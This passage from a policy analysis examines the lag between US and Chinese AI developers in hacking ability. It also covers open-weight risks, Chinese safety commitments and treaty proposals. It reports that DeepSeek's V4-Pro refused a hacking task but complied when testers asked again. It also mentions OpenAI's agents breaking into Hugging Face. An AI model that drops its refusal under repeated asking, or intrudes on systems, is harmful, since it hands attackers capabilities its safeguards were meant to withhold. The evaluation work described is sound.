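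| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu), V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The gap in hacking ability has narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months, and it can close quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a UK–US test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3's successor, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three of AISI's newer cyber ranges.

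The true lag may be longer than these figures. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so they may have reached the same scores earlier. Public tests may also overstate the followers' abilities, because followers can train for them. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

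### How long a slowdown by US companies could last

Suppose American developers reach a threshold first and all stop there. If the best outsider is five months behind and keeps up its pace, it will reach the threshold about five months later. A three-month pause to build safeguards would end before then. During a one-year pause, the outsider would have the dangerous ability for about the last seven months, perhaps without any safeguards, and the American companies would have lost their lead.

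The measured lag can overstate the time available, because it records how long the leaders took to cover the distance and not how long the followers will take. In Mozilla's estimate, the time horizon of closed models was 1.74 times as long as that of open ones. The closed models' horizon had been doubling every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

But the open models' horizon was doubling every 3.9 months. If the leaders stopped, the followers would need only

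3.9 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 3.1 months

to catch up.

On the other hand, the followers may slow down if the leaders do. Some of them use distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If American companies kept new models off the market, these followers would have nothing new to copy. If their pace fell by half, they would take ten months to close a five-month lag.

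*America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that because of this dependence, coordination among US companies might be enough. It admits this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Without that measurement, it would be unwise to count on the followers slowing down.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year US lead over China, of which the United States might use six months to make its systems safe. The same share of a five-month lead would be about five weeks, slightly less than the training delay that Anthropic announced in November.

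Governments can lengthen the lead over Chinese developers in ways that companies can't. Those developers have limited access to computing power, partly because of American export controls on chips, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Anthropic thinks that stricter controls on chips, cloud access and distillation could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. That estimate comes from a hypothetical scenario, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from such controls. Still, it shows how much an agreement among companies depends on what their government does.

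### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can still respond if someone discovers late that the model has crossed a threshold. It can monitor users, ban some, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

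Some abilities are likely to be discovered late, because a test can miss what users later draw out. AISI's July figures probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, since its testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. Developers who release open weights therefore have to apply the threshold before release and leave a wider margin below the danger level.

Outside evaluations usually come after a model's release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why that order works badly for open weights. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. AISI published its comparison with Claude Mythos 5 on 8 December, 34 days after the weights became available to download. If the result had crossed a threshold, nobody could have acted on it. The 12 days between the model's release and the publication of its weights could be the start of a better practice,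 in which a developer offers a model only through its own service until an outside evaluator has finished testing it.

The low cost of running DeepSeek's V4-Pro adds to the problem. A full attempt at AISI's 32-step range cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro is much less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

Developers outside the agreement who publish their weights would also limit what the common floor for hacking could achieve. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in April, and Claude Mythos 5 came out later, so a model that matches Mythos 5 on harder ranges could very probably complete the 32-step range too. If every Accord signatory had adopted the floor in April, it would have kept this level of ability behind safeguards for at most about seven months, until Moonshot published its weights.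 A higher floor would work better for now, because Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest range, while OpenAI's Astra models had solved Zero Energy by the start of December.

Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

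The US government hasn't closed this gap. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The government's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly excludes open ones, though the list of models it covers is secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

### What Chinese developers have promised

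In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments set no level of ability at which a company must stop, so they resemble the White House commitments of 2023 more than the Seoul ones.

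Some Chinese frameworks come closer to thresholds. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia that requires developers to test for extreme risks before release. TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10^26 operations, close to the level in South Korean and Californian law. GCSP argues that governments with very different systems now worry about the same four dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

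Moonshot went beyond promises by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in October. It did this without a treaty or a known agreement with its rivals. But its previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

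Little is known about whether Chinese companies comply with their commitments. The best evidence comes from outsiders who test models after release. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after testers asked again a few times. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, but not whether a company has a working safety team or what it found before release.

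A shared worry about AI also does not mean that Chinese companies would stop at the same point. Zhipu is one of the three Chinese developers that signed at Seoul, and jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The American companies' thresholds for automated AI research are meant to catch an ability close to this.

### Whether an agreement among companies is enough

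The Trump administration acts as though an industry agreement is enough for now. This view assumes that the signatories will reach each threshold first, that they can build safeguards before outsiders catch up, and that somebody will use the months in between to prepare defenses. These assumptions are plausible for hacking. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. The assumptions are less plausible for biological weapons, because vaccines and disease surveillance take longer to improve than software.

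Others see an agreement among companies as a prototype for government rules. The Accord leaves room for later laws, and GCSP expects states to start with narrow, practical measures, such as reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours, and build on them. This approach can work only if companies produce tests and procedures that governments can copy, and governments act before developers outside the agreement catch up.

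Civil aviation has relied on treaties since 1919, and governments agreed a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. GCSP therefore simplifies the history when it says that aviation and nuclear power adopted rapid incident reporting without waiting for international treaties. These examples support starting with something narrow, but the nuclear one also shows that governments can agree a narrow treaty quickly after a serious accident.

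The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very small. Lifland argues that reducing it that far would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

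Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly over how much time safety needs. But even the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September is longer than every lag in the table above. Both think states will have to be involved, but Lifland would make that the first priority.

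The time it takes to build a threshold's safeguards therefore matters more than the number of companies that sign. A company can start vetting customers for a hacking model within weeks, which is much shorter than the lag. Protecting weights against the most capable states could require the years-long pause that Karnofsky warned of, which is longer than any estimate of the lag.

### What a conditional treaty would add

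*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would work much like an if-then commitment between states. If a training run used more than a set amount of computing power, auditors would have to examine the model, the developer's security and how the developer is run. An international network of government safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Development below the threshold, or above it with acceptable risks, could continue.

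Governments can start with computing power because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it possible to detect them and deny access to them. Companies that agree on a hacking test can't cut off a rival's chips if it ignores the test, or find an undeclared data centre in another country. States could also pool their records of chip sales, which a treaty's inspectors would need in order to look for secret training runs.

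A company also can't make promises for its government. A government that can order a company to withdraw a model could also order it to keep developing one for military use, or build one itself. Even if six American companies kept every promise in a shared agreement, Chinese officials would still not know what the US government was doing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each state would restrain itself only if it were confident that the other was also constrained, as in the assurance game between companies.

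A treaty would not improve the tests. Scholefield and colleagues accept that current evaluations can't certify that a model is safe, so the institutes would face the same unclear results as the companies' evaluators. The proposals they review also set different thresholds for oversight, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest is 100,000 times below the level that China, South Korea and California have settled near. Negotiators would have to agree on a number and then keep revising it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

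Governments have so far taken much smaller steps. The incident hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either side to test or withhold a model. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

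The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact could cover developers that the Accord leaves out, because the G20 includes the United States and China, but the current proposal has no threshold.

The two governments could get closer to one without a treaty by widening what the hotline covers. Each could agree to tell the other when a model built in its country passes a named test, such as completing a particular cyber range, and what safeguards the developer has added. Neither would have to admit inspectors. Each would have to take the other's word about unreleased models, but once a developer published a model's weights, the other side could run the test itself.
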